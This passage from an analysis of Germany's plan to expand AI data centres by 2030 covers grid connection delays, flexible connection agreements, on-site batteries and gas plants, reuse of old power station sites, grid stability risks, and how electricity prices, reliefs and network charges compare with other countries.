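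The criticism is fair, but deadlines suit some stages better than others. It is reasonable to set operators a deadline for answering a request. The chief executive of the solar developer Enviria reported waits of up to 40 weeks for a grid promise, and wants automatic compensation when operators miss their deadlines. A deadline for the finished connection is harder to enforce. If a transformer takes three to five years to arrive and a high-voltage project takes 10 to 15, an operator may miss the date through no fault of its own. Compensation would still give operators a reason to order equipment early and hire more planners. BDEW and VKU would prefer deadlines for the authorities that process permits, which would help with new lines but also exempt their own members.

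The coalition has promised a separate distribution grid package, with the main points due by the end of 2026. The package is meant to halve the time that grid projects take, put data on free capacity on a central platform and guarantee industrial companies a connection by a fixed date. So far these are declarations of intent, and it is unclear whether a data centre would count as an industrial company. Neither package is likely to lead to many new power lines by 2030, so they would help meet the target mainly by freeing up reserved grid capacity by the end of 2027.

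### Can AI sites move to where the grid has room?

Meeting the AI target requires about 1,400 MW of additional IT connection load between 2026 and 2030, or roughly 1,750 MW of grid connection capacity. In theory, four sites of the average size in the TSOs' first round could be enough, and they would not have to be in Frankfurt.

Distance matters little for training a model, because the developer can send the data in advance. Sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 22 hours over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. But training needs a lot of power in one place, because thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Ten substations with 20 MW each are therefore a poor substitute for one with 200 MW. Bitkom names grid capacity, a green electricity mix and low prices as factors that can decide where such sites go.

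Data centres that answer users' questions can also be further away than developers often assume. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, so an extra 500 kilometres of cable adds 5 milliseconds to the round trip. A chatbot commonly takes several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word, so nobody would notice the difference. The delay matters more when a program makes many requests one after another. With those extra 500 kilometres, an AI system that queries a database in Frankfurt 100 times in sequence would lose half a second. Controlling machines in a factory may require a computer on site or nearby.

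The location of customers' data is a bigger obstacle. Companies already keep much of it with cloud providers in and around Frankfurt, and AI services that use this data run best beside it. Bitkom calls this "data gravity". Cloud providers also prefer to keep several data centres close together so that they can copy data between them almost instantly. Ordinary cloud computing is therefore harder to move than AI. Unlike training, serving AI users is work that operators can spread over many small sites, so a substation with 10 or 20 MW to spare can be useful.

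Fibre links are a minor cost for a large site. If a new cable costs 100,000 euros per kilometre, two separate 50-kilometre routes cost 10 million euros, about 1 percent of the cost of a billion-euro building. Land is generally cheaper outside the big cities, though a plot beside a substation can be expensive anywhere. Staff are harder to find. A data centre has few permanent employees, but it needs hundreds of workers during construction and specialists in cooling and high-voltage equipment who can arrive quickly when something fails. Bitkom gives Hesse its highest rating for connectivity and for its existing network of data centres and service companies. Schleswig-Holstein and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which lead on grid capacity and green power, have few other strengths in its comparison.

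These ratings are averages for whole states, but a developer needs capacity at a particular substation. Hamburg is close to some of Germany's best wind areas, yet its DSO has stopped granting large connections. A remote site may also have no heating network to supply, so it would not earn the 34 points for location under rules like Netze BW's. A company willing to train its models in Mecklenburg instead of Frankfurt can also consider other European countries, where the connection may come sooner and the electricity may be cheaper.

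## Can a data centre start before its full grid connection is built?

A grid operator that cannot guarantee a data centre 100 MW at all times can sometimes supply 60 MW all the time, or 100 MW nearly all the time. A developer who accepts such a connection can open earlier and cover the shortfall with batteries or a gas plant, or reduce demand by slowing computing. Other developers look for sites at closed power stations where high-capacity grid lines are still in place.

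### Flexible connection agreements

In 2025 the German parliament gave flexible connection agreements a legal basis in Section 17(2b) of the Energy Industry Act. According to the federal government, these agreements can limit how much power a customer draws, either at certain times or permanently, and a site can grow as the grid operator provides more capacity.

The limit can be static or dynamic. With a static limit, the contract fixes the hours in advance, for example 60 MW on winter weekdays from 5 to 8 pm and 100 MW otherwise. The data centre can plan around this, but has to reduce its power use even on evenings when the grid has spare capacity. With a dynamic limit, the grid operator sends a signal only when a line or transformer is close to its maximum load. The data centre loses less computing time this way, but it needs equipment that responds reliably, and its lenders need an estimate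 of how often the signal will come.

Dynamic limits can free a lot of capacity at substations with two transformers, where the operator keeps about half the capacity in reserve in case one fails. An interruptible customer could use part of this reserve and reduce its load after a failure. Such failures are rare, so the customer might have to reduce its load for only a few hours a year, but it would have to respond within minutes.

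If every new data centre accepted a split of 60 percent firm and 40 percent interruptible power, grid operators would have to guarantee only 2.2 to 2.3 GW for the 2030 target, instead of 3.6 to 3.9 GW. That is the largest possible reduction, because such agreements help only where power is short. They don't create free switch bays, which transmission system operators (TSOs) lack most, and they are of little use in places like Rommerskirchen, where the local grid has one megawatt available. A new site also still needs its line and substation, which take about three years even under good conditions.

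The law leaves the details to the parties, so the government has promised to work towards model agreements for data centres as an industry standard. Fachagentur Wind und Solar, a German agency for wind and solar power, already has a model contract for generating plants, with separate modules for permanent agreements and for those that end once the grid operator has finished its expansion. A data centre could use the same structure, but it needs different terms on notice and on the length of interruptions. A wind farm that has to stop loses only revenue, while a data centre operator may be unable to meet its commitments to customers.

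The construction cost contribution also needs settling. *Was sollte in flexiblen Netzanschlussvereinbarungen geregelt werden und welche Fallstricke lauern?* (Franke, 2025) treats it as a special issue in agreements under Section 17(2b). At 100 euros per kilowatt, paying the full rate for the 40 MW of interruptible power in a 100 MW connection would cost the developer 4 million euros. That is little for a data centre, but charging the full rate for power that the grid operator may withdraw seems unfair.

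### Should flexibility be compulsory?

Under the grid package, a TSO could make a connection depend on a flexible agreement, but only if it proves that capacity is limited. The Bundesnetzagentur would have to approve the specific limit. In its August position on the bill, Bitkom (2026) welcomed these conditions but wanted the agreements to remain voluntary, because it feared they would otherwise become a standard requirement for data centres.

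Bitkom proposes dividing each connection request into a firm minimum, equal to what the grid can always supply, and a flexible part that the grid operator may restrict only during actual congestion. A permanent limit would not count as flexibility. This divides the risk sensibly, because a bank can lend against the firm part. Bitkom cites Belgium, rather than a German data centre, as evidence that flexible agreements work.

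Its members disagree about whether flexibility should also improve a project's place in the queue. Some want contractually secured flexibility to count in the ranking because it lets the operator connect more customers. Others object that data centres would fall behind batteries and other customers that can adjust more easily. The first group has the better argument as far as the grid is concerned, but such a rule would favour batteries even more, which already hold most of the promised capacity.

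Bitkom also wants the Bundesnetzagentur to produce a standard framework for the high and medium-voltage grids within twelve months of the law taking effect. Even if parliament passes the package in January 2027, the framework might not arrive until the start of 2028, just after the latest date by which a typical new site needs a grid connection promise to count towards the 2030 target. Developers who want their sites to count will therefore mostly have to negotiate their own contracts.

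A developer who starts with part of the power needs to keep its claim to the rest. The cabinet's bill would let distribution system operators (DSOs) take back connection capacity that a customer has not used for five years, if the customer is unlikely to need it permanently. The operators would have to give twelve months' notice and consider planned growth, spare capacity for safety and investments already made. Most data halls can fill within five years, so the rule should not deter developers from opening in stages.

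### What would the interruptions cost?

Suppose a site has 60 MW of firm and 40 MW of interruptible power. Overhead adds a quarter to the computers' power use, so the site can house 80 MW of computing equipment. The site trains AI models, and its computers run at 80 percent of their design load on average, or 64 MW. With overhead, the whole site draws 80 MW. During an interruption it may draw only 60 MW, which leaves 48 MW for the computers. The site loses 16 MWh of computing for each hour of interruption.

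A battery that delivers 20 MW for four hours (80 MWh) can supply the missing power during short interruptions. The table shows the share of the year's computing that the site loses, based on an assumed number and length of interruptions.

| Interruptions per year | Without a battery | With an 80 MWh battery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, 4 hours at a time | 0.3% | none |
| 300 hours, 4 hours at a time | 0.9% | none |
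| 300 hours, 12 hours at a time | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 hours, 12 hours at a time | 2.9% | 1.9% |

With 300 hours of interruptions a year, the site without a battery loses as much computing as it would by shutting down completely for three days. With only the 60 MW firm connection, the developer could install 48 MW of computing equipment instead of 80 MW. The additional 32 MW would do more than 40 times as much computing in a year as the site loses to interruptions.

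The battery can also pay for itself. If an AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kW and rent for 3 euros an hour, each kilowatt-hour they go without loses 2 euros in rent, many times the price of the electricity. The 300 hours of interruptions then cost 9.6 million euros a year. If each interruption lasts four hours, the battery costs 16 million euros, at an assumed 200 euros per kilowatt-hour of storage, and pays for itself in under two years. Twelve-hour interruptions need a battery three times as large, which takes about five years to pay for itself.

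Batteries help less if the site has no spare grid capacity for recharging. In the example, the data centre normally leaves 20 MW of its connection unused, and the battery takes about four and a half hours to recharge. If the computers ran at full load all year, they would need the whole 100 MW, and the operator could recharge the battery only by slowing them down. Long interruptions on several cold, windless days in a row would also leave too little time to recharge. Data centres' existing backup batteries are no substitute, because they typically last only the few minutes until the emergency generators start.

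The same limit might have little effect on an ordinary cloud site. At average German utilisation, its 80 MW of computing equipment and the overhead together draw less than the firm 60 MW. Demand from business customers is higher during working hours, so some interruptions would still affect them, but much less than one would expect from the 40 MW in the contract.

### Can AI sites reduce their load on request?

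In May 2025 the American start-up Emerald AI tested this at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Its software cut the power use of a cluster of 256 graphics processors by 25 percent for three hours while electricity demand was high. It slowed or paused work that could wait and left urgent tasks alone. Three hours is long enough to help with an evening peak. However, the cluster probably drew only about a quarter of a megawatt, so the reduction was several hundred times smaller than the 40 MW in the example.

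In August 2025, Google agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce machine-learning work when the grid is under strain. Google can keep such a promise much more easily than a company that rents out data-centre space, because it runs its own data centres and decides which of its tasks can wait.

Bitkom considers it generally impractical to throttle servers at short notice, because customers need their systems to be available, secure and resilient. This is largely right for colocation, because the operator doesn't control its tenants' servers and may owe them uninterrupted power. A tenant such as a bank, for example, won't pause its payment system to relieve an overloaded local transformer.

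The objection is weaker for AI training. A company that trains its own model can save its progress, pause for a few hours and continue. Idle chips are expensive, but in the example the pauses reduce their work by less than 1 percent. The company would lose far more if it had to wait three more years for a firm connection before switching the chips on, because newer chips would have overtaken them by then. Interruptions matter more when a customer has rented the site for a project with a fixed deadline, or when the chips answer users' questions.

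The government could therefore reasonably expect some flexibility from new AI training sites, but not from every data centre. BCG's *Powering AI Through Grid-Positive Data Centers* takes a similar approach for Northwest Europe, modelling combinations of flexible computing, on-site equipment and different kinds of grid access to find the cheapest supply. The analysis covers 2030 to 2035, when German operators could use such combinations more widely.

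### Gas plants beside the data centre

Some operators want to generate the power that the grid cannot yet supply. According to Clean Energy Wire, Siemens Energy was in talks in July 2025 with data centre operators who planned their own gas plants in Germany. The American operator CyrusOne and the German utility E.ON planned a 61 MW gas plant for a data centre in Frankfurt. The data centre was to open with a grid connection in 2026, and the gas plant was to supplement the grid supply in 2029, so that the site would not depend solely on the delayed expansion of the regional grid.

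Gas is not a particularly quick solution. The four years from the announcement to the planned start are no shorter than the wait for many grid connections at substations with spare capacity, though much shorter than the wait for a new line. Large turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had already sold out its heavy-duty models through 2028. Plants of around 60 MW can use smaller turbines or gas engines, which may arrive sooner. The developer also needs a gas pipeline with enough capacity.

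The emissions permit is a smaller hurdle. Generators need one if they burn at least 50 MW of gas, and a 61 MW plant with an efficiency of 45 percent burns about 136 MW. According to Slaughter and May, the procedure for backup generators includes public participation. The permit replaces most other permits for the generators, and the authority can let construction begin before it finishes its review.

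Such a plant emits about 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. If it runs for 8,000 hours a year, it emits about 220,000 tonnes, and its owner pays more than 16 million euros for emission allowances at an assumed price of 75 euros per tonne. If it runs for only 500 hours, when the grid is short of capacity, the allowances cost about 1 million euros. These figures exclude fuel. CyrusOne's plant could later switch to as much as 25 percent hydrogen, but if that share is by volume, as is usual, emissions would fall by only about 9 percent, because hydrogen contains much less energy per cubic metre than natural gas.

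Using a gas plant as the main supply also conflicts with the Energy Efficiency Act. As of March 2026, the act still required data centres, from 2027, to match all the electricity they use each year with renewable power. In its strategy, the government acknowledged that companies wanted to use fossil power where grid connections were scarce. It offered them a dialogue with the energy industry on long-term renewable contracts and on supplying their own power in ways that help the grid. It also said it wanted to strengthen on-site renewable generation.

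However, on-site renewables cannot replace a large data centre's grid connection. A data centre that draws 80 MW on average uses about 700,000 MWh a year. A solar park in Germany would need roughly 700 MW of capacity and about seven square kilometres of land to generate that much, and it would still supply no power on a winter evening.

Powering all the new capacity in the target would take about 60 gas plants like the one in Frankfurt. Gas is more useful as a temporary supply for a few sites that already have part of their grid connection. It covers long interruptions better than a battery does, and a plant that runs for only a few hundred hours causes limited emissions. However, an operator who has paid for a gas plant may want to run it for much longer if the full connection comes late.

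### Can developers use old power plant sites?

A closed power station often leaves a switchyard, high-voltage lines and industrial land. In September 2026, the Munich investment firm Advisum presented plans for a 900 MW battery and a 100 MW data centre at the former Isar 2 nuclear plant in Bavaria (McGovan, 2026, *Large battery storage and data centre planned at former German nuclear plant*). Bavaria's economics minister, Hubert Aiwanger, called the site ideal because of its transmission lines.

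The data centre can be built before the reactors are dismantled. According to idowa's *Milliardeninvestition in KI und Energie am Kernkraftwerk Isar*, the project is to be built beside the switchyard within three to four years, which would be between autumn 2029 and autumn 2030 if counted from September 2026. PreussenElektra, the plant's operator, does not expect to finish dismantling the reactors until spring 2040. idowa's *Der Rückbau von Isar 1 und 2 in Essenbach und die Frage* (2026) lists batteries, data centres and nuclear fusion among its ideas for the time afterwards. Plans that depend on the reactor land would therefore come too late for the 2030 target.

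A closed power plant's lines do not guarantee a grid connection for a data centre, because they were used to feed power into the grid rather than draw it out. Isar 2 supplied about 1,400 MW. Since it closed, the region has had to bring in more electricity from elsewhere, and the lines that carry it may be full when a data centre needs power. The nearby substation is being extended for SuedOstLink, a cable under construction that will carry wind power from the north. The ministry says a further extension could connect more batteries or other facilities, but a transmission system operator (TSO) must still find a switch bay and check the grid for each one.

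Batteries and data centres compete for the same sites, though they can also share a connection, which earns extra points in the TSOs' maturity procedure. A battery can charge when the data centre needs little power and support it when the grid is full. Most of the power station projects announced so far are mainly or entirely for batteries:

| Site | Planned battery | Planned data centre |
|---|---|---|
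| Isar, Bavaria | 900 MW | 100 MW |
| Boxberg, Saxony | 400 MW | None announced with the battery |
| Brunsbüttel, Schleswig-Holstein | 254 MW | None announced with the battery |

The Boxberg battery will occupy land where a coal plant's cooling towers stood (Hochwarth, 2026, *Wo einst Kühltürme standen, entsteht jetzt ein 1,6-GWh-Stromspeicher*). Vattenfall's battery at the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant is due in 2028, while the company will be dismantling the reactor into the 2030s (Jendrischik, 2026, *Batteriespeicher Brunsbüttel*). Batteries can use these sites sooner than data centres can because they need no large building and no tenants.

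The utility EnBW also plans a battery and a data centre at its former nuclear plant in Neckarwestheim, near Stuttgart. It presented the plans to the local council in September 2026, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Kraftwerksareal in Neckarwestheim*. By November the data centre had become controversial. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Streit in Neckarwestheim* describes a visit by supporters and opponents to a comparable site, and reports doubts that the data centre would replace the millions the municipality once received from nuclear power. If the project depends on a new connection from TransnetBW, it will be too late for the 2030 target, because TransnetBW's earliest connection date in the first round was 2032.

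*Germany’s Uniper pivots to data centres with a €5bn plan* (Dina, 2026) reports that the energy company Uniper is investing about 5 billion euros in data centres and flexible power plants by 2030 and has named more than ten power plant sites that suit data centres, three of them well advanced. Some of these sites may be outside Germany. The most interesting German one is Staudinger, east of Frankfurt, where Uniper has set aside about 46 hectares on the former cooling tower site. The industry website Baxtel reported that Uniper was still looking for investors and had not settled the size of the project.

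Uniper is also selling part of the Staudinger land to TenneT for a new 380,000-volt switchyard. The companies expect it to create extensive capacity for new customers in the Rhine-Main area earlier than previously planned, according to Rigzone's *TenneT, Uniper Partner for Power Station for Frankfurt Region*. The switchyard could help the Frankfurt cluster more than a data centre on the same land would, because it can serve many sites. Even a large power station site may therefore need a new switchyard before it can supply data centres.

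### Why do sudden load changes endanger the grid?

A power grid has to balance generation and consumption at every moment. Large AI sites make this harder because thousands of chips often calculate in step, then wait briefly while they exchange results, so the site's power draw falls and rises again within seconds. At a 200 MW site, a swing of half the load is a change of 100 MW. The German government says such rapid changes occur mainly at commercial data centres, not scientific ones. Operators can smooth them with batteries, or with software that starts and stops the chips in stages.

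It is more dangerous when many sites disconnect at once. A lightning strike or a damaged line can lower the voltage across a region for a fraction of a second. Data centres protect their servers by switching to batteries and then to generators. In July 2024, a faulty line in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre cluster, caused six voltage dips in under 90 seconds. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, removing 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Many backup systems had counted the dips and kept their sites off the grid until staff reconnected them by hand.

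When so much demand disappears, power stations briefly generate too much electricity, and frequency and voltage rise. The continental European grid keeps reserves for a sudden imbalance of up to 3,000 MW. Data centres in Hesse drew roughly 900 MW on average in 2025, assuming they matched the national averages for utilisation and overhead. If developers built all the projects announced there, the figure could reach about 2,500 MW. A single fault would probably not disconnect all of them, but losing them all would use up most of that reserve. A much smaller loss could still cause problems by suddenly raising the local voltage.

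Technical connection rules can reduce the risk by requiring a data centre to stay connected during short voltage dips, limiting how fast its load may change and making it return to the grid in steps after a fault. The same rules matter for flexible agreements, because a site that instantly drops 40 MW on the operator's signal could disturb the grid.

Germany already has technical connection rules for each voltage level (Technische Anschlussregeln), and the EU has had a network code for large consumers since 2016. Both were written when regulators did not expect clusters of AI sites. In its strategy, the government called on the operators of the high and extra-high-voltage grids to develop new requirements with the industry as quickly as possible and add them to both the German rules and the EU codes, but it set no deadline. The existing EU code applied to new connections only three years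 after its adoption. A new European rule with a similar transition would come too late for most sites that open by 2030, so the German rules will matter more for the target.

The government considers new rules essential for connecting many data centres quickly in the same region, but it names no project delayed by the lack of them. Delays have probably been modest so far, because a grid operator can write its own requirements into each contract. However, this requires extra studies, and a developer active in several grid areas may have to meet different requirements in each. The greater risk is that the rules come too late, because developers order transformers and backup power systems years before opening. If the rules are issued after that, developers may have to replace equipment or accept a lower power limit until they do.

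## What do data centres pay for electricity, and does the price drive AI computing abroad?

Electricity is usually a data centre's largest running cost, and in Germany it is expensive. A new AI site without special reliefs pays about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2026, roughly twice what large users in France paid in late 2025. The price influences where companies build AI data centres, but the chips cost far more each year than the electricity they use. Price therefore matters less than the German government suggests in its strategy, where it assumes that companies choose places with cheap and reliable power.

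### What makes up the price?

Large companies negotiate their own supply contracts, so nobody publishes what a particular data centre pays. The closest official figures are averages for companies that use 70 to 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, which BDEW (2026) compiled from Eurostat data in August. In Germany, these companies paid an average of 14.4 cents per kWh in 2025. That excludes the part of the electricity tax that manufacturers can reclaim but data centres cannot, which adds 2 cents per kWh for data centres.

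No official 2026 figures exist yet for users of this size, so the table includes estimates for an AI site with 100 MW of computing equipment, 80 percent average utilisation and a PUE of 1.2. The site uses about 840 GWh a year (100 MW × 0.8 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours), so each cent per kWh adds 8.4 million euros to its annual electricity bill.

| Cents per kWh | Official average, 2025 | Estimate for 2026 | Estimate for 2026 with reduced network charges |
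|---|---|---|---|
| Power and supply | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Network charges | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Levies and other non-refundable charges | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Electricity tax that only manufacturers reclaim | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 16.4 | 15.1 | 13.5 |

The estimate for power starts from a wholesale price of 8.9 cents per kWh, the 2026 figure in slides by the energy consultancy BFE Institut für Energie und Umwelt, and adds 0.6 cents for the supplier. The network capacity charge is 100 euros per kilowatt of peak draw, which for 120 MW comes to 12 million euros a year, or 1.4 cents per kWh. The operator also pays a smaller network charge for each kWh. Actual network charges vary considerably between grid areas.

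Two levies account for most of the third row, one for connecting offshore wind farms (0.94 cents) and one for supporting power stations that also supply heat (0.45 cents). A third levy, the surcharge for special grid use, is 1.56 cents on the first gigawatt-hour but at most 0.05 cents after that, so it hardly affects a large data centre.

The date of the supply contract can affect the price more than any of these levies. Wholesale prices rose in 2026 because of the war in Iran. New contracts for small and medium-sized industrial companies cost 16.0 cents in January and 18.6 in August, according to BDEW. A data centre that had to buy all its power in August could pay 2 or 3 cents more than the estimate. BFE's slides show the wholesale price falling to 7.7 cents from 2029, which would save the site 10 million euros a year compared with 2026.

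### How does Germany compare with other countries?

Only seven of the 30 European countries in BDEW's comparison for the second half of 2025 had higher electricity prices than Germany for users of 70 to 150 GWh. The last column shows the price difference multiplied by the example site's 840 GWh.

| Cents per kWh | Power and supply | Network | Levies and taxes | Total | Yearly bill compared with Germany |
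|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 86 million euros less |
| Norway | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 82 million less |
| France | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 61 million less |
| Sweden | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 60 million less |
| Denmark | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 12.0 | 20 million less |
| EU average | 9.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 19 million less |
| Germany | 9.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 14.4 | |
| Ireland | 13.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 17.2 | 24 million more |

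More than half of the price gap with France comes from the electricity itself. If Germany abolished all network charges and levies for data centres, they would still pay 9.9 cents, well above the full French price of 7.2 cents. France has many nuclear plants, and Norway and Sweden have a lot of hydropower. German relief measures can narrow the price gap with these countries but not close it.

The totals leave out taxes that some companies can reclaim. In Germany, data centres pay 2 cents more than the table shows. In Sweden, which abolished its reduced electricity tax for data centres in 2023, they pay 3 to 4 cents more, so Sweden's price advantage is smaller than the table shows.

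A site that uses 840 GWh belongs in the next class up, which starts at 150 GWh. In that class, German prices were more than double French prices in late 2025, according to *Industriestrompreise* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Some countries have so few users of this size that their averages are less reliable.

Newer figures exist only for much smaller companies. Eurostat's *Non-household electricity prices fall further in 2026* (2026) covers users of 500 to 2,000 MWh in the first half of 2026. They paid 9 cents in Finland, 12 in Sweden and 27 in Ireland, compared with an EU average of 18. Prices in Finland and Sweden rose by almost 19 percent in a year. The Nordic advantage has probably shrunk for data centres too, though it remains large.

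In the United States, industrial companies paid an average of 7.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first half of 2025. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste compare this with 18.5 cents for the largest German users, which is 2.5 times as much. Their German figure includes taxes that many companies get back, while the American average covers industrial users of every size. The 15.1 cents estimated above is about twice the American average. American prices also vary widely by state. Industry in California and Massachusetts paid about 17 cents, but an AI company can choose a cheaper state.

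### Which reliefs reach data centres?

Germany lowers companies' electricity costs through several reliefs, some open to all users and others only to industries on official lists. The table shows what each relief is worth to the example site, or would be worth if the site qualified.

| Relief | Do data centres qualify? | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable power support from the federal budget | Yes | 55 million euros |
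| Subsidy to transmission charges | Yes | 4 million or more |
| Reduced network charges for steady users | Yes, if their load is steady enough | 13 million |
| Reduced electricity tax | No | 17 million |
| Industrial power price | Apparently not | 16 million |
| Reduced levies | Apparently not | 10 million |
| Carbon cost compensation | Not without EU approval | 19 to 26 million |

The most valuable relief is that electricity users no longer pay the levy for renewable power, which was 6.5 cents per kWh in 2021. The federal government has since taken over the cost and set aside 16.2 billion euros for it in 2026.

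The government is also giving the transmission system operators 6.5 billion euros in 2026 to reduce their charges. Customers connected directly to the transmission grid benefit most, and others benefit indirectly through their distribution system operator. In its strategy, the government promises to continue both payments to help data centres, among others. BFE Institut für Energie und Umwelt questions whether the transmission subsidy will become permanent, so investors planning 20 years ahead can't rely on it.

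Manufacturing, farming and forestry companies can reduce their electricity tax from 2.05 cents per kilowatt-hour to the EU minimum of 0.05 cents. Data centres pay the full rate because they provide information services. BFE thinks the reduction could be extended to more companies. Extending it to all data centres would cost the federal government almost 900 million euros a year, based on the 44 TWh they could use in 2030.

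The newer industrial power price, which the European Commission approved on 16 April 2026, covers several thousand companies in 91 sectors from 2026 to 2028. The government gives chemicals, plastics, glass and semiconductor production as examples. The scheme lowers the wholesale price by up to half, but not below 5 cents, and EU rules limit the aid to half of a company's consumption. The data centre strategy, adopted a month before the approval, does not name the scheme among the measures that help data centres, and there is no sign that data centres are among the 91 sectors. The same applies to the reduced levies for electricity-intensive industries such as steel and cement.

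Compensation for carbon costs is the relief the government most wants to extend to data centres. Power stations pass on the cost of their emission allowances in the price of electricity. At an allowance price of 75 euros per tonne and the EU's factor for Germany of 0.72 tonnes per megawatt-hour, this adds 5.4 cents per kWh. Companies on the EU's list get back up to 75 or 80 percent of this cost, calculated on only part of their consumption. A data centre would get back about 3 cents per kWh. An estimate cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste is lower, at up to 15 percent of the total electricity price, or just over 2 cents.

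The Commission added 22 sectors to the list in January 2026, but data centres were not among them. To be added, a sector has to prove that it exceeds thresholds for electricity use and foreign trade. Data centres could find this hard if the Commission assesses information services as a whole, since the average company in that sector uses only 500 to 2,000 MWh a year. Large data centres would have a better chance if they were assessed as a separate sector.

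Compensation is meant to stop companies from moving outside the EU to avoid carbon costs, but German data centres compete with sites in France, Finland and Norway as well as the United States. Power stations in those three European countries take part in the same emissions trading system as Germany's. Carbon costs account for little of the difference in electricity prices between two countries with the same carbon price, unless one burns more coal and gas.

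Data centres can get about half of the electricity price reductions available to German industry. The federal network regulator and the cartel office calculated the price for a factory using 24 GWh a year, as of April 2025. It was 19.1 cents per kWh without reductions and 12.6 cents with every available reduction in network charges, taxes and levies. Of the 6.5 cents saved, 3.4 came from lower network charges, which a data centre with a steady load can also get. Most of the remaining savings were available only to companies in eligible industries.

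### What could the reform of network charges change?

A customer that uses more than 10 GWh a year can apply for an individual network charge if its load is steady enough. Its yearly consumption divided by its peak load must be at least 7,000 hours. The maximum discount is 80 percent at 7,000 hours, 85 percent at 7,500 and 90 percent at 8,000.

An AI site that averages 80 percent of its maximum draw reaches 7,008 hours and only just qualifies. It will probably do better, because the test uses the highest power the site actually drew, not the capacity it reserved. Many ordinary data centres can also pass, although they use much less than their design load. One that averages 57 percent of its design load and never exceeds 65 percent reaches almost 7,700 hours.

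This discount conflicts with the flexible connection agreements that the government wants to promote. A site with a maximum draw of 100 MW and an average of 80 MW also has 7,008 hours. If the grid operator limits it to 60 MW for more than 40 hours a year, it falls below 7,000 hours and loses the whole discount, worth about 11 million euros. That is more than the 9.6 million euros in chip rent it would lose in 300 hours of interruptions. A battery could prevent this by supplying the site during interruptions and recharging later.

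According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the think tank Agora Energiewende and three partner organisations argued in 2024 that the rule rewards companies for drawing power evenly even when the grid is overloaded, and can make critical situations worse. The rule dates from a time when large power stations ran around the clock and steady customers suited them, but a grid with a lot of wind and solar power needs customers who can adjust their consumption.

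The Bundesnetzagentur is redesigning the entire system of grid charges in a procedure called AgNES (Allgemeine Netzentgeltsystematik Strom), which it opened in May 2025. It planned to settle the basic rules by the end of 2026. The regulation behind the present charges expires at the end of 2028, so the new system is due in 2029. In its slides, BFE predicts charges that vary over time and says that today's split between a price per kilowatt and a price per kilowatt-hour may end.

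Developers planning a data centre for 2030 therefore cannot safely rely on the present discounts. If the discount for steady users ended without a replacement, the example site would pay 1.6 cents more per kWh, or 13 million euros more a year. A charge based on reserved capacity would be worse for half-empty colocation sites than for AI sites, which use more of their connection. It would also give developers a reason to order less spare capacity, which the one-off construction cost contribution does not do.

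Time-varying network charges would probably not persuade AI operators to pause their chips. Suppose the charge rises to 8 cents per kWh in the 1,000 most difficult hours of the year. A site that cuts its draw by a quarter in those hours saves 1.9 million euros in network charges but loses about 40 million euros in chip rent, at the 2 euros per kWh from the flexible connection example. The charge would have to exceed 1.60 euros per kWh to make a pause worthwhile. Operators might still use cheap hours to charge batteries or run work that can wait. Time-varying charges would affect factories much more, because their output is worth less per kilowatt-hour.

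The government wants the Bundesnetzagentur to take account of data centres that can prove they are flexible or that supply waste heat. A lower charge for flexible data centres would be easy to justify, because flexibility reduces the cost of the grid. Supplying waste heat helps the climate and local heating networks, but it reduces grid costs only if it replaces electric heating in the same area.

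### How much of the total cost is electricity?

An AI data centre's largest cost is its hardware. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI site cost 50 to 60 billion dollars, of which about 35 billion went to Nvidia. Nvidia's share is roughly 30 million euros per megawatt for chips and related equipment. The German spending figures for 2025 suggest that the building and its technical systems cost around 13 million euros per megawatt.

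At these prices, the example site needs 3 billion euros of hardware and 1.3 billion euros of buildings. At 8 percent interest, the hardware costs about 750 million euros a year if the owner writes it off over five years, and the buildings cost about 130 million a year over 20 years. The table adds the cost of electricity at different prices. It leaves out staff, repairs and land, and assumes that chips and buildings cost the same everywhere.

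| Electricity price | Electricity per year | Total per year | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, estimate for 2026 (15.1 cents) | 127 million euros | 1,010 million euros | 13% |
| Germany, reduced network charges (13.5 cents) | 114 million | 1,000 million | 11% |
| France (7.2 cents) | 61 million | 940 million | 6% |
| United States, average (7.4 cents) | 62 million | 950 million | 7% |
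| Finland (4.2 cents) | 35 million | 920 million | 4% |
| Ireland (17.2 cents) | 145 million | 1,030 million | 14% |

Moving from Germany to France would halve the electricity bill but lower the total cost by only about 7 percent. Moving to Finland would lower the total cost by about 9 percent. Electricity would make up 17 percent of the German total if the hardware cost 20 million euros per megawatt, and 10 percent if it cost 40 million.

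Electricity is a larger share of costs for a colocation operator, who does not pay for the servers. With a utilisation of 57 percent and a PUE of 1.43, a 100 MW colocation site uses about 710 GWh a year, which costs 108 million euros at the German price. The building costs about 130 million euros a year, so electricity makes up 45 percent of the operator's costs. This is why the industry talks about electricity prices so much. However, colocation operators usually pass the electricity bill on to their tenants, for whom it is a smaller share of costs because they also pay for the hardware.

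### Does the price decide where data centres are built?

The industry says the price of electricity drives AI computing abroad. Béla Waldhauser speaks for an alliance of digital infrastructure companies within eco, the German internet industry association. Waldhauser argued in eco's *Data Centre Strategy Remains Too Vague on Electricity Prices and Energy Efficiency* (2026) that "international competitiveness hinges on the price of electricity" and asked for concrete measures instead of announcements. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst (2026), called the high energy prices a clear competitive disadvantage and wanted relief for data centres and telecommunications networks. The German Datacenter Association also wants lower electricity costs.

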